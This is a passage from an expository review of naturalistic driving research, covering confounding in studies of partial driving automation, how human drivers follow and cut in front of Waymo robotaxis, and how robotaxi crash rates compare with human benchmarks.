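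The two sides partly agree. Guo and colleagues accept that crashes and near-crashes are different kinds of event. Knipling accepts that events can help to predict which drivers will crash, and that researchers can compare a specific event with a specific type of crash, such as hard braking with rear-end collisions in traffic. (He reports a correlation of 0.21 between drivers' near-crashes and crashes, but that number is the regression coefficient behind the 23 percent increase.) He also suggests weighting the events so that their mix matches the crashes of interest.

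In the newest test, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, coders rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes, and the researchers compared each severity level with crashes and with ordinary driving. They concluded that near-crashes can inform models of moderate and severe events, but that more work is needed on their value for studying extreme crashes.

Another approach is to calculate how close a near-crash came to being a crash. TRB's *Naturalistic Driving Study*, a page of project summaries, describes a method that feeds the drivers' actions and the vehicles' speeds and positions into a physical model. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second when the driver starts braking at 4 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before the speeds match, leaving 7.5 metres between them. If the driver had looked away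 for one more second, the gap would have been 10 metres when braking began, and the car would have hit the van at about 4.5 metres per second.

Researchers could combine such calculations with glances recorded during assisted driving to estimate how often a long look away would have ended in a collision. But the estimate would depend on what the automation would have done in that extra second, which the recordings rarely show.

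### Automation goes on where driving is easier

Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013) warn in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world* that recording real driving does not guarantee scientific rigour. In the loaned cars, for example, drivers had 0.18 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles with both functions on and 0.49 in all driving without automation, which makes automated driving look almost three times as safe.

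Of the 47 events without automation, 40 happened below 40 mph, where junctions, parked cars and queues are common and most of the systems were unavailable. Above 40 mph, the rate without automation was 0.16, slightly lower than the rate with it. Automation's whole apparent advantage is due to confounding, a difference in conditions that looks like an effect of the system.

Even above 40 mph, drivers used the automation more on interstates and less in rain and restricted traffic, so driving with and without it took place in different conditions. A busy suburban road at 45 mph and an empty interstate at 70 mph both pass the speed filter but expose drivers to different hazards.

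Researchers have several ways to make the comparison fairer. The simplest is to adjust for exposure with a Poisson model, a standard model for counts of rare events:

$$\log(\text{expected events}) = \log(\text{miles}) + a + b\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 with automation on and 0 with it off, and $e^b$ is the ratio of the two rates. The mileage term allows for one condition having more driving than the other. It treats every mile as equally risky, so researchers have to add terms for the type of road, the weather and so on. With a few dozen events, they cannot add many.

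Matching pairs similar periods of driving before any modelling. For the AAA Foundation's analysis of people driving their own cars, the Virginia Tech team paired each epoch of automated driving with one in which the same driver had the same system available but off. The two epochs also matched on day of the week, time of day and speed, so one person's commute was not compared with another's weekend trip. But traffic and weather can still differ between two Tuesday mornings, and each added condition makes a match harder to find.

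Comparing drivers with themselves removes stable differences such as age, skill and a general taste for risk, but not differences within the same person from day to day. Someone may switch the system on because they are tired. They may also do so because they want to answer a message, a possibility the AAA Foundation's report raises. If many drivers do this, the recordings would show more texting with the system on, just as they would if automation led drivers to text.

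Assigning automation at random would address the problem that drivers choose when to use it. The Utah team came closest by telling drivers to leave the automation off on one random day each week. They could study glances and secondary tasks this way because both happen on every trip. A randomised comparison of crashes would need the mileages in the table above, and drivers who followed the instructions.

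### Two answers from the same loaned cars

Virginia Tech researchers have analysed the safety-critical events in the loaned cars twice. In 2018, Russell and colleagues found no significant relationship between automation and the event rate (p = 0.68). In 2019, a different team working for the AAA Foundation found a significantly higher rate with automation on (p = 0.04).

The 2018 analysis counted events per mile, and only above 40 mph. That left 31 of the 71 events: 13 with both functions on, 11 with one on and seven with neither. The 2019 analysis counted events per minute at all speeds, and put driving with one or both functions on in a single group. It left out 17 events because the team could not determine whether the automation was on.

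Both analyses include the same 13 and 11 events with automation on, so all 17 missing events must come from driving without it, which cuts that count from 47 to 30. The table shows how much the rates depend on these choices. The last three rows are divisions of the published totals. The 2019 team instead averaged the rates of individual drivers and got 0.20 events per 1,000 minutes with automation on and 0.10 with it off.

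| Method | Automation on | Automation off |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: per 1,000 miles above 40 mph, 31 events | 0.18 with both functions, 0.22 with one | 0.16 |
| Per 1,000 miles at all speeds, 71 events | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 2019: per 1,000 minutes at all speeds, 54 events | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Per 1,000 minutes at all speeds, 71 events | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When all speeds are combined, automated driving looks much safer per mile but more dangerous per minute. The published miles and minutes imply an average speed of about 62 mph with automation on and 19 mph with it off, so driving with it off must include a lot of time in queues and at traffic lights. A car at 62 mph passes far more road and traffic in a minute than one that is barely moving. The 2019 rates therefore mostly compare minutes of motorway driving with minutes of town driving.

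With the missing events restored, the per-minute rate with automation on is 1.3 times the rate with it off, rather than about 2.1 times. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected ratio is about 0.8 to 2.2, which includes 1, meaning no difference. This assumes that the 2019 team kept the corresponding minutes of driving in its total.

The unit of exposure and the missing events are enough on their own to explain why the borrowers had more events with automation on. The AAA Foundation suggests that the borrowers were exploring the automation's limits, and some probably were.

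The 2018 analysis is the fairer comparison because it leaves out slow town driving, but it has very few events. Based on its counts, the event rate with both functions on was 1.12 times the rate with neither, with a confidence interval from about 0.45 to 2.8. These results are consistent with automation more than halving the event rate or nearly tripling it.

The 30 owners had more events, because the team recorded each of them for about a year. They had four crashes and 155 near-crashes. In the 147 events where the team could tell whether the automation was on, at least one function was on in 45 and none was on in 102. The average driver had 0.23 events per 1,000 minutes with automation and 0.20 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.30). This analysis also includes minutes at all speeds, so it has the same weakness as the 2019 analysis of the loaned cars.

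The owners were more distracted with both functions on, but this did not clearly show up in their crashes and near-crashes. They were doing a secondary task in 14 of the 45 events (31 percent) with automation on, compared with about half of the events without it. This difference was not significant either. Perhaps automation handles many situations where a distracted driver would otherwise brake late, or perhaps distraction during automated driving leads to a rare type of crash that 30 people would not have in a year.

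### Volunteers, cameras and older cars

Everyone in these studies agreed to have a camera pointed at their face. People who drink and drive, have a suspended licence or simply dislike surveillance are less likely to volunteer, and researchers often screen out some of those who do volunteer. To meet university insurance rules, Russell and colleagues excluded anyone with certain offences, such as drink-driving, or more than three violations in five years. Their volunteers were also aged 25 to 54, so the study left out the youngest and oldest drivers, who have the highest crash rates per mile.

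Equipment can also affect which drivers and trips a study includes. The AAA Foundation's study of owners began with 50 cars, but the team dropped 20 because its software could not reliably read the automation symbols on their dashboards. The remaining 30 drivers therefore represent only owners of cars whose symbols the software could read. Glare also hid the automation's status for parts of some trips, particularly in Teslas, and the team left those parts out of its baseline sample. If drivers behave differently in low sun, the sample underrepresents that behaviour.

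Comparing participants' first hour of driving with later hours could only detect an effect of the cameras that wears off. If someone speeds a little less for a whole year because of the cameras, the comparison would show no change. Researchers often say that participants soon forget the cameras, but Virginia Tech based its judgement that the 100-Car equipment had little effect after the first hour on a list of equipment features, with no supporting measurements.

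Researchers could test whether cameras change how people drive by logging speed and braking for a few weeks with a camera-free recorder, then adding the cameras. Any such change matters less in comparisons between automated and manual driving, as long as the cameras affect both equally. They may not affect phone use equally, because drivers might hide it more carefully when they are supervising a system.

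A loaned car changes behaviour in other ways. Participants had an unfamiliar and often expensive car for only four weeks. Rau and colleagues add that participants received free access to local high-occupancy toll lanes. That could have moved some of their driving onto roads where the automation works well, although the study was meant to show where people choose to use it.

Driving automation changes faster than researchers can study it. The loaned cars were 2015 to 2017 models, and the Teslas ran version 8.0 of the software. Russell and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that every model in the study had since changed. If newer cars need less correction, drivers may become less attentive, or the cars may simply require less supervision. The owners' data offer slight evidence of the first possibility. Among drivers of the Teslas, which actively kept the car centred, 9.3 percent of glances at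 non-driving tasks lasted longer than two seconds with both functions on, compared with 6.7 percent in the whole sample. The Teslas were only part of a 30-car study, so a few drivers could account for the difference.

### Many events from a few drivers

A study can contain thousands of events and still tell us about very few people. Two observations of the same driver are usually more alike than two observations of different drivers, so the second adds less information than a new driver would. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

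$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per driver and $\rho$ measures how alike a driver's observations are. If $\rho$ is 0, they are no more alike than observations of different people, and if it is 1, they are identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

The AAA Foundation's analysis used 200 epochs in which the owners had both functions on, an average of 6.7 for each of the 30 drivers. If $\rho$, the correlation between epochs from the same driver, were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 5.7 × 0.2 = 2.14, and the 200 epochs would give about as much information as 94 independent ones.

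The loss is greater when researchers follow a few people closely. In the Tesla trial, 14 people triggered 3,858 warnings, or about 276 each. Even if $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 28.5 and the warnings are equivalent to about 136 independent ones. Recording these people for another year would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of drivers divided by $\rho$, which is 140 here. Recruiting another 14 people would double that limit. The formula also assumes that every driver contributes equally. The loss is worse when they do not, as with the lockouts in this trial, most of which came from one driver.

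The owners' crashes and near-crashes were unevenly spread. With automation on, owners averaged 1.5 events each, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard deviation would have been about 1.2 if everyone had had the same risk and exposure. Part of the spread is explained by some drivers using automation much more than others. But one driver had about 1.3 events per 1,000 minutes with automation on and only 0.1 with it off, so including or excluding that person could change the result.

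Both Virginia Tech teams used mixed models, which allow each driver to have a different underlying rate, so their significance tests account for much of this clustering. The confidence intervals calculated above from raw counts do not, so they are probably too narrow. Clustering matters less when researchers compare each driver with and without automation, because the driver's usual habits affect both conditions. But drivers may also differ in how they respond to automation, and measuring that variation requires more drivers.

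### What insurance claims and crash reports add

Insurers and the police record far more crashes than any instrumented fleet. Guo (2010), in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, points out that crash databases also have little selection bias, whereas naturalistic studies include only people who agreed to take part.

In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. By contrast, IIHS had earlier found that automatic emergency braking with forward-collision warning roughly halved the rate of police-reported crashes in which a car ran into the back of another. Cars with partial automation usually also have emergency braking, so they may be safer than older cars for reasons unrelated to the automation.

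Driving automation may affect crash risk while it is on even if insurance claims show no clear benefit. Insurers usually know which features a car has, but not whether the driver was using them when it crashed. Suppose people use the system for a fifth of their miles, mostly on motorways, and only a tenth of their crashes would otherwise happen during those miles. If the system prevented half of those crashes, total crashes would fall by 5 percent. Detecting a fall that small would take about 6,100 crashes among cars without the system and nearly as many among cars with it. A harmful effect of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

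Since 2021, NHTSA has also required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports show that such crashes happen and help investigators decide where to look, but they don't include the miles driven with the system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. A popular system can have more reported crashes than a rarely used one even if it is safer. Carmakers whose cars send data back can count the miles for their whole fleet. To compare crash rates fairly, outside researchers would also need the roads, weather and speeds for those miles, and the same details for manual driving in the same cars.

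## How do people behave around vehicles that drive themselves?

The studies described so far filmed people using driving automation. To learn how other drivers treat an automated vehicle, researchers need recordings of encounters between the two, and instrumented ordinary cars have captured very few.

### Why instrumented cars rarely capture an encounter

SHRP 2, the largest collection, is too old to show how people drive around robotaxis. It stopped recording in 2013, and Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Newer recordings may include robotaxis, but an ordinary car's CAN bus has no signal that shows whether the vehicle ahead is driving itself. A person or an image-recognition program would have to spot the robotaxi's roof sensors in the road video.

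Encounters with driverless vehicles are also rare. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in every 4,400.

Suppose that 100 instrumented cars each cover 10,000 miles a year on those roads, that their drivers follow another vehicle for half of that distance, and that Waymo's share of the vehicles ahead matches its share of the miles. The study would then record

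$$100 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{4{,}440} \approx 113$$

miles behind a Waymo in a year, or about four and a half hours at 25 mph. At the near-crash rate of Virginia Tech's loaned cars, 30 per 100,000 miles, those miles would produce 0.03 near-crashes.

The third assumption is the weakest, because Waymo's cars are concentrated in parts of each urban area, and drivers who live there would meet many more of them. The cars also covered about 14 million miles a month in late 2025, over four times the 2024 average, though across more places. A study that recruited drivers from neighbourhoods where the cars are concentrated could now record far more encounters, but still very few near-crashes.

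### Recording people from the robotaxi

Researchers can study how people behave around automated vehicles by using recordings from the vehicles' own sensors instead of from cameras in other people's cars. An automated vehicle already has to measure the position and speed of everyone around it to drive. Every clip contains at least one automated vehicle, and researchers know which one it is.

Waymo has released the most widely used public recordings of this kind. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, track the vehicles around each Waymo ten times a second. One part of the collection has 1,000 clips of 20 seconds, and a larger part, released in 2021, has 103,354 such clips, or 574 hours of driving. Researchers can compare how people drive behind a Waymo with how they drive behind a human driver, often on the same street.

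The clips are short, and nothing links a driver in one clip to the same driver in another, so researchers can't see whether people change their behaviour as they encounter more robotaxis.

There are also doubts about the measurements. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared that dataset with their own helicopter video of driverless robotaxis in Phoenix, filmed in January 2023. They found that Waymo's clips contain too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position using later frames as well as earlier ones, which smooths out sudden movements. The clips also show vehicles running software from before 2021, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between cities and software versions could explain part of the mismatch.

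### Do people follow a Waymo more closely?

Three studies of Waymo's clips each reach a different conclusion. The usual measure is time headway, roughly the time the following car would take, at its current speed, to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, compared 274 cases of a person following a Waymo with 1,032 of a person following a human-driven car. Headways did not differ significantly, and response times were almost the same, at 1.84 seconds behind a Waymo and 1.80 behind a person. The clear difference was in stopped traffic, where drivers halted about 2.2 metres behind a Waymo and 3.3 metres behind a person, after subtracting the length of a car.

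Hu and colleagues also found that short times to collision were more common behind a Waymo. Most of these were probably harmless, because a car creeping up to a queue can have a time to collision under two seconds and still stop with light braking. Readings that combined a time to collision under two seconds with a need for hard braking made up 0.28 percent of those behind a Waymo and 0.19 percent of those behind a human-driven car.

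Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing the Road*, found that drivers followed a Waymo more closely than a human-driven car at low speed and less closely at high speed. They compared 229 cases behind a Waymo with 1,246 behind a human driver, all on highways. Their fitted lines give time gaps of about 1.6 seconds behind a Waymo and 1.8 behind a human driver at 30 km/h, but 2.0 and 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. Above 43 km/h, people also held a steadier speed behind a Waymo. The abstract reports the opposite, but the results section matches the fitted model. Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers may be curious about the robotaxi at low speed, where they feel in control, and trust it less at high speed. They add that they could not ask the drivers, so these explanations are guesses.

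Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, collected 264 cases of drivers following a Waymo and 1,376 of drivers following a human-driven car. They sorted the drivers into non-aggressive and aggressive groups and left out drivers who fit neither. The last two rows of the table combine the two groups, weighted by number of drivers.

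| Drivers | Vehicle ahead | Number | Mean time headway | Typical variation in own speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | Waymo | 89 | 2.75 s | 1.02 m/s |
| Non-aggressive | Human-driven | 892 | 2.69 s | 1.27 m/s |
| Aggressive | Waymo | 112 | 2.24 s | 1.79 m/s |
| Aggressive | Human-driven | 358 | 1.98 s | 2.05 m/s |
| Both groups | Waymo | 201 | 2.46 s | 1.45 m/s |
| Both groups | Human-driven | 1,250 | 2.48 s | 1.49 m/s |

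Wen and colleagues grouped drivers separately for each kind of lead vehicle, and classed 56 percent of those behind a Waymo as aggressive, compared with 29 percent of those behind a human-driven vehicle. Within each group, drivers behind a Waymo kept a slightly longer headway and a steadier speed, but both differences almost disappear when the groups are combined. The group labels may mean different things in the two conditions, so the combined results are the more reliable comparison.

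All three studies use the same public collection, so many of their clips probably overlap. Together they suggest that any average difference in headway is small, perhaps a few tenths of a second, and that its direction depends on speed and on how researchers select the clips.

### The driver or the vehicle ahead?

Other studies have found shorter headways behind automated vehicles, and their authors often conclude that people drive differently when they see one. *Beyond behavioural change* questions this conclusion, using recordings from the self-driving cars of the ride-hailing company Lyft. It tests three other explanations:

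- The two groups of drivers may have been recorded in different situations, such as steady driving or pulling away from a light.
- Automated vehicles may vary their speed less than people do.
- Automated vehicles may differ from people in their general driving style.

All three contributed to the shorter headways.

As an invented example of the first explanation, suppose that everyone keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds in steady traffic and 2.5 seconds while speeding up. If steady driving makes up 80 percent of the recordings behind automated vehicles and 50 percent of those behind human-driven vehicles, the average headways are 1.7 and 2.0 seconds. The automated vehicles appear to make people follow more closely, although no driver has changed any habit.

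Under the second explanation, automation affects how closely people follow, whether or not they recognise that the car ahead is automated. A driver behind a car that rarely brakes sharply needs less spare distance, and would presumably follow a smooth human driver just as closely.

A similar effect appeared in the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), where drivers kept longer margins when automated trucks made up more of the traffic. They followed each type of vehicle as closely as before, but were more often behind a truck. Gaps were below 1.5 seconds for 28.3 percent of the time they spent behind cars and only 13.2 percent of the time they spent behind trucks.

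*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers moving into the lane ahead of a Waymo robotaxi with 3,172 cases ahead of other vehicles nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the others, and the difference remained when the speeds were similar. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the robotaxi's caution, and that others have learned that it brakes reliably.

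However, the evidence for greater danger is weak. In 91.4 percent of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing, yet Alhuraish and colleagues treat the cutting car's higher speed as a sign of risk. Gaps under 5 metres were also less common in front of a Waymo (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent). The distance measurements are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. That is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances over the same few seconds.

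### Following a car with a fake sensor on the roof

Field trials can separate a vehicle's appearance from the way it drives. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, did this on a quiet 3-kilometre road in the Netherlands, using the same professional driver and the same Toyota Prius in every run. In some runs the car had a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. Eighteen men, driving their own cars, met the Prius in ten runs each. The team had shown them pictures of both versions beforehand, and all of them said they could tell the two apart during the runs.

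In each run, the participant watched the Prius approach at 40 km/h and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which he would have pulled out in front of it. He then followed it for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

Participants were willing to pull out into a significantly smaller gap in front of the "self-driving" car, and left a shorter headway after overtaking it, but they did not follow it significantly more closely. Half kept a longer headway behind it than behind the ordinary Prius, and half kept a shorter one. The GPS receivers that measured the headways were accurate to 4 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in a quarter of a second, so the trial could have missed a small difference.

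Before the last three "self-driving" runs, each participant read a short text that described the automation as either safe or unreliable. After the positive text, the average gap at which participants would pull out fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. After the negative text, it barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. This is modest evidence that what people believe about a robotaxi affects how boldly they drive around it, because each group had only eight or nine people, and they gave a hand signal instead of actually pulling out.

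Soni and colleagues also summarise three smaller trials of how closely drivers follow other vehicles. In one of them, a Chinese trial of ten drivers by Zhao and colleagues (2020), people who trusted automated vehicles followed them more closely than they followed human-driven ones, sceptics kept further back, and neutral drivers followed both at the same distance. These opposite reactions could cancel out in an average, and may explain the even split among the Dutch participants.

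The other two trials took place in the United States with nine drivers each. One of them, *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, used Texas A&M University's automated Chevy Bolt. In both trials, drivers kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the automated car. People would be expected to drive more smoothly behind a steadier car, whatever they believe about it.

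The trials suggest that following distance depends mostly on how the vehicle ahead moves, while the decision to pull out in front of a vehicle depends more on what people expect it to do. In a simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), people's driving differed significantly depending on whether the automated vehicle yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. None of these trials is large enough to show how common each reaction is.

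### When people drive into robotaxis

Goodall (2021) notes in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that in 73 percent of the crashes reported in California for vehicles in autonomous mode, the automated vehicle was hit from behind. This could be a sign that people regularly follow robotaxis too closely, but a vehicle that rarely hits anything will have a high share of crashes caused by others even if other drivers treat it normally.

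Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions that companies must send to NHTSA and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In two-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, other drivers rear-ended a driverless Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. At the human rate per mile, about 22 crashes of each kind would have occurred.

Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40 percent lower than human drivers, with a confidence interval from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. This makes a large increase unlikely, but it does not show that people follow Waymos carefully. A car that brakes early and gently might be hit less often even if the drivers behind it were closer or less attentive.

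Later crashes show a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
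| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Many of these crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a red light, as any driver would, so its automation probably had little to do with them. It may have contributed to a few others. One Waymo stopped because it had detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another started to move, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights. Either action can surprise a driver behind who expects the car to behave like a person.

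The reports seldom include what the driver behind expected. In one from San Francisco, published by NHTSA and dated February 2026, the light turned green, the Waymo moved off and then slowed for the queue ahead, and the car behind hit it. The report would be the same whether that driver was looking at a phone or was watching the green light and assuming the Waymo would keep going.

### Joining the two views

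Waymo's clips show where the following car was, and the crash reports describe how it hit the robotaxi. Neither source shows where the following driver was looking, what they meant to do, or whether they knew the car ahead was automated. Without that last fact, researchers can't tell a reaction to automation from a reaction to an unusually cautious car.

A study could fill most of these gaps by fitting recorders to the cars of people who live where robotaxis are common and obtaining the robotaxi operator's logs for the same streets. If robotaxis made up 1 percent of the traffic there, the 100 cars in the earlier calculation would together drive about 5,000 miles a year behind one. This would be enough to study glances and following distances, but it would yield only one or two near-crashes.

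Researchers would first have to align the two recordings, because their clocks may differ by seconds. Both contain the following car's speed, one from the car's own CAN bus and the other from the robotaxi's lidar. A program could align the recordings by matching the two speed curves, much as Fridman and colleagues used bumps and turns.

The face camera would show whether the driver looked at the robotaxi, but not whether the driver recognised it as one. Asking after every encounter would give away the purpose of the study, so researchers could show participants a few clips of their own drives at the end and ask what they had noticed. The operator could also have employees drive some of the same vehicles by hand, with the sensors still on the roof. Comparing these with the driverless ones would separate the effect of the vehicle's appearance from the effect of how it drives. Soni and colleagues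 made a similar comparison with their Prius, but not in everyday traffic.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Soni and colleagues recorded both cars and asked participants how much they trusted the Prius, but did not track their gaze. Zhang and colleagues filmed robotaxis and the traffic around them from a helicopter, but could not see inside the cars. A 2024 study listed by MIT's transportation research centre, CTL, examined gaze in both directions when vehicles and pedestrians met at road crossings in everyday traffic. None of these combined a robotaxi's own recording with video of the driver behind it.

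## How have the recordings been used to build and test automated vehicles?

Recordings of ordinary drivers are useful to developers of automated vehicles even when the recordings include no automated vehicles. Researchers and companies have used these recordings to estimate how often people crash, model how quickly an attentive driver responds to a hazard, simulate traffic, and train software.

### How often do people crash?

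A fair comparison between automated vehicles and people has to count the same kinds of crash on both sides. California required a report of every crash that Google's early test cars had, however minor, but people often don't report theirs. Google commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to make a fairer comparison. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2016) graded Google's crashes on the severity scale that the institute had used for SHRP 2.

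Level 1 covers crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Level 2 covers other crashes with at least about $1,500 of damage. Level 3 covers minor contact and riskier kerb strikes. The team left out Level 4, which is mostly clipped kerbs. The counts come from Blanco, Atwood and colleagues' project slides, *Safety on City Streets*.

| Severity | Google crashes in 1.3 million miles | SHRP 2 crashes in 34.0 million miles | SHRP 2 crashes with a known police report |
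|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 | 120 | 34 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 179 | 12 |
| Level 3 | 7 | 633 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 932 | 46 |

Google's cars had 11 crashes, or about 8.5 per million miles. That is about six times the rate for human drivers in SHRP 2 if only the 46 crashes with a known police report are counted (1.4 per million miles), but less than a third of their rate if all 932 crashes are counted (27 per million miles).

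The comparison with national statistics changed in the same way. In its summary of the work, VTTI (2016) gives 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles for the United States and 8.7 for Google's cars. Blanco and colleagues then assumed that 25 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of damage-only crashes go unreported, so they counted each reported injury crash as 1.33 crashes and each reported damage-only crash as 2.5. This raised the U.S. rate to 4.2. Leaving out Google's seven minor crashes lowered its rate to 3.2.

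Four crashes are too few to establish that Google's cars were safer. The 95 percent confidence interval for their crash rate runs from about 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles, which includes the human rate of 4.2. The evidence on minor crashes was stronger, since Google's rate was significantly below that of SHRP 2 drivers. However, test drivers in Google's cars could take over, so these results reflect the software and the drivers together.

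The national rate also seems to use the wrong unit. Police record a collision between two cars as one crash, although it involves two crashed vehicles. Google's rate counts crashes per mile driven by its own cars, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, gives national police-reported rates for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If the 1.9 in the 2016 study also counts crashes, the adjusted human rate should have been about 7.5 instead of 4.2, which would favour Google's cars more.

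### A benchmark for San Francisco's streets

Crash rates differ by location as well as by severity. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that injury crashes on freeways are almost 3.5 times as frequent per mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Because of such differences, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, wanted a human crash rate for the streets of San Francisco, where it operated. Public datasets do not break down miles driven by type of location, and national crash data include only police-reported crashes, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023).

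The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech recorded ride-hail drivers across 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI's fleet was larger, and Virginia Tech's had more precise instruments. Some cars were in both studies, so the researchers could see which crashes each method missed. Cruise developed a statistical model that combined the results.

According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles. Sixty-six crashes were Level 2 or worse, a rate of 11.8 per million miles, so about 82 percent of the estimated crashes were minor. The benchmark therefore depends mainly on how well the researchers detected light contact.

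In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, a Waymo team (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) measured the crash record from 1.76 million driverless miles in San Francisco against several human benchmarks. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes included | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Human rate | Waymo rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
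| All reported, except while parked | 16.5 | National police reports | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| All reported, except while parked | 16.5 | San Francisco police reports, adjusted for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 1.57 |
| As above, without impacts that changed speeds by under 1 mph | 8.0 | San Francisco police reports, adjusted for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 0.76 |
| All reported, including while parked | 19.4 | Ride-hail recordings | 64.9 | 0.30 |
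| Only those with a police report | 1.7 | San Francisco police reports | 5.9 | 0.29 |

The first row makes Waymo look much worse than it is, because it compares every scrape involving a Waymo with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for this kind of comparison. The ride-hail row probably makes Waymo look better than it is, because the recordings include kerb strikes that caused no damage, which a robotaxi company would not have to report. The third row also favours Waymo, because it leaves out the lightest Waymo impacts but not the lightest human ones.

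The second row depends on a national estimate of how many crashes go unreported, which may be too low for California, where police record unusually few damage-only crashes relative to injury crashes. The last row is a closer match, but it includes only three Waymo crashes. Kusano and colleagues say researchers can't yet draw firm conclusions about minor crashes.

### What the robotaxi comparisons now show

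Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name, so they did not need to estimate unreported crashes. They judged that people would, or might, have reported 22 percent of 736 crashes. These included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag, or 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

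Whether Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger in Phoenix or San Francisco depends on which crashes researchers count. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the advantage at 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes puts it at 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco. The two comparisons cover different periods, but California's sparse reporting of minor crashes probably explains much of the reversal, because it makes San Francisco's human drivers look safer in a count of all police reports.

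Comparisons of injury crash rates depend much less on these choices. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark includes an adjustment for an assumed 32 percent of human injury crashes that go unreported. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

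Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among driverless crashes that met a severity threshold, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those with a passenger. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark. This is a rough calculation, since Jang's sample covers several operators and an earlier period.

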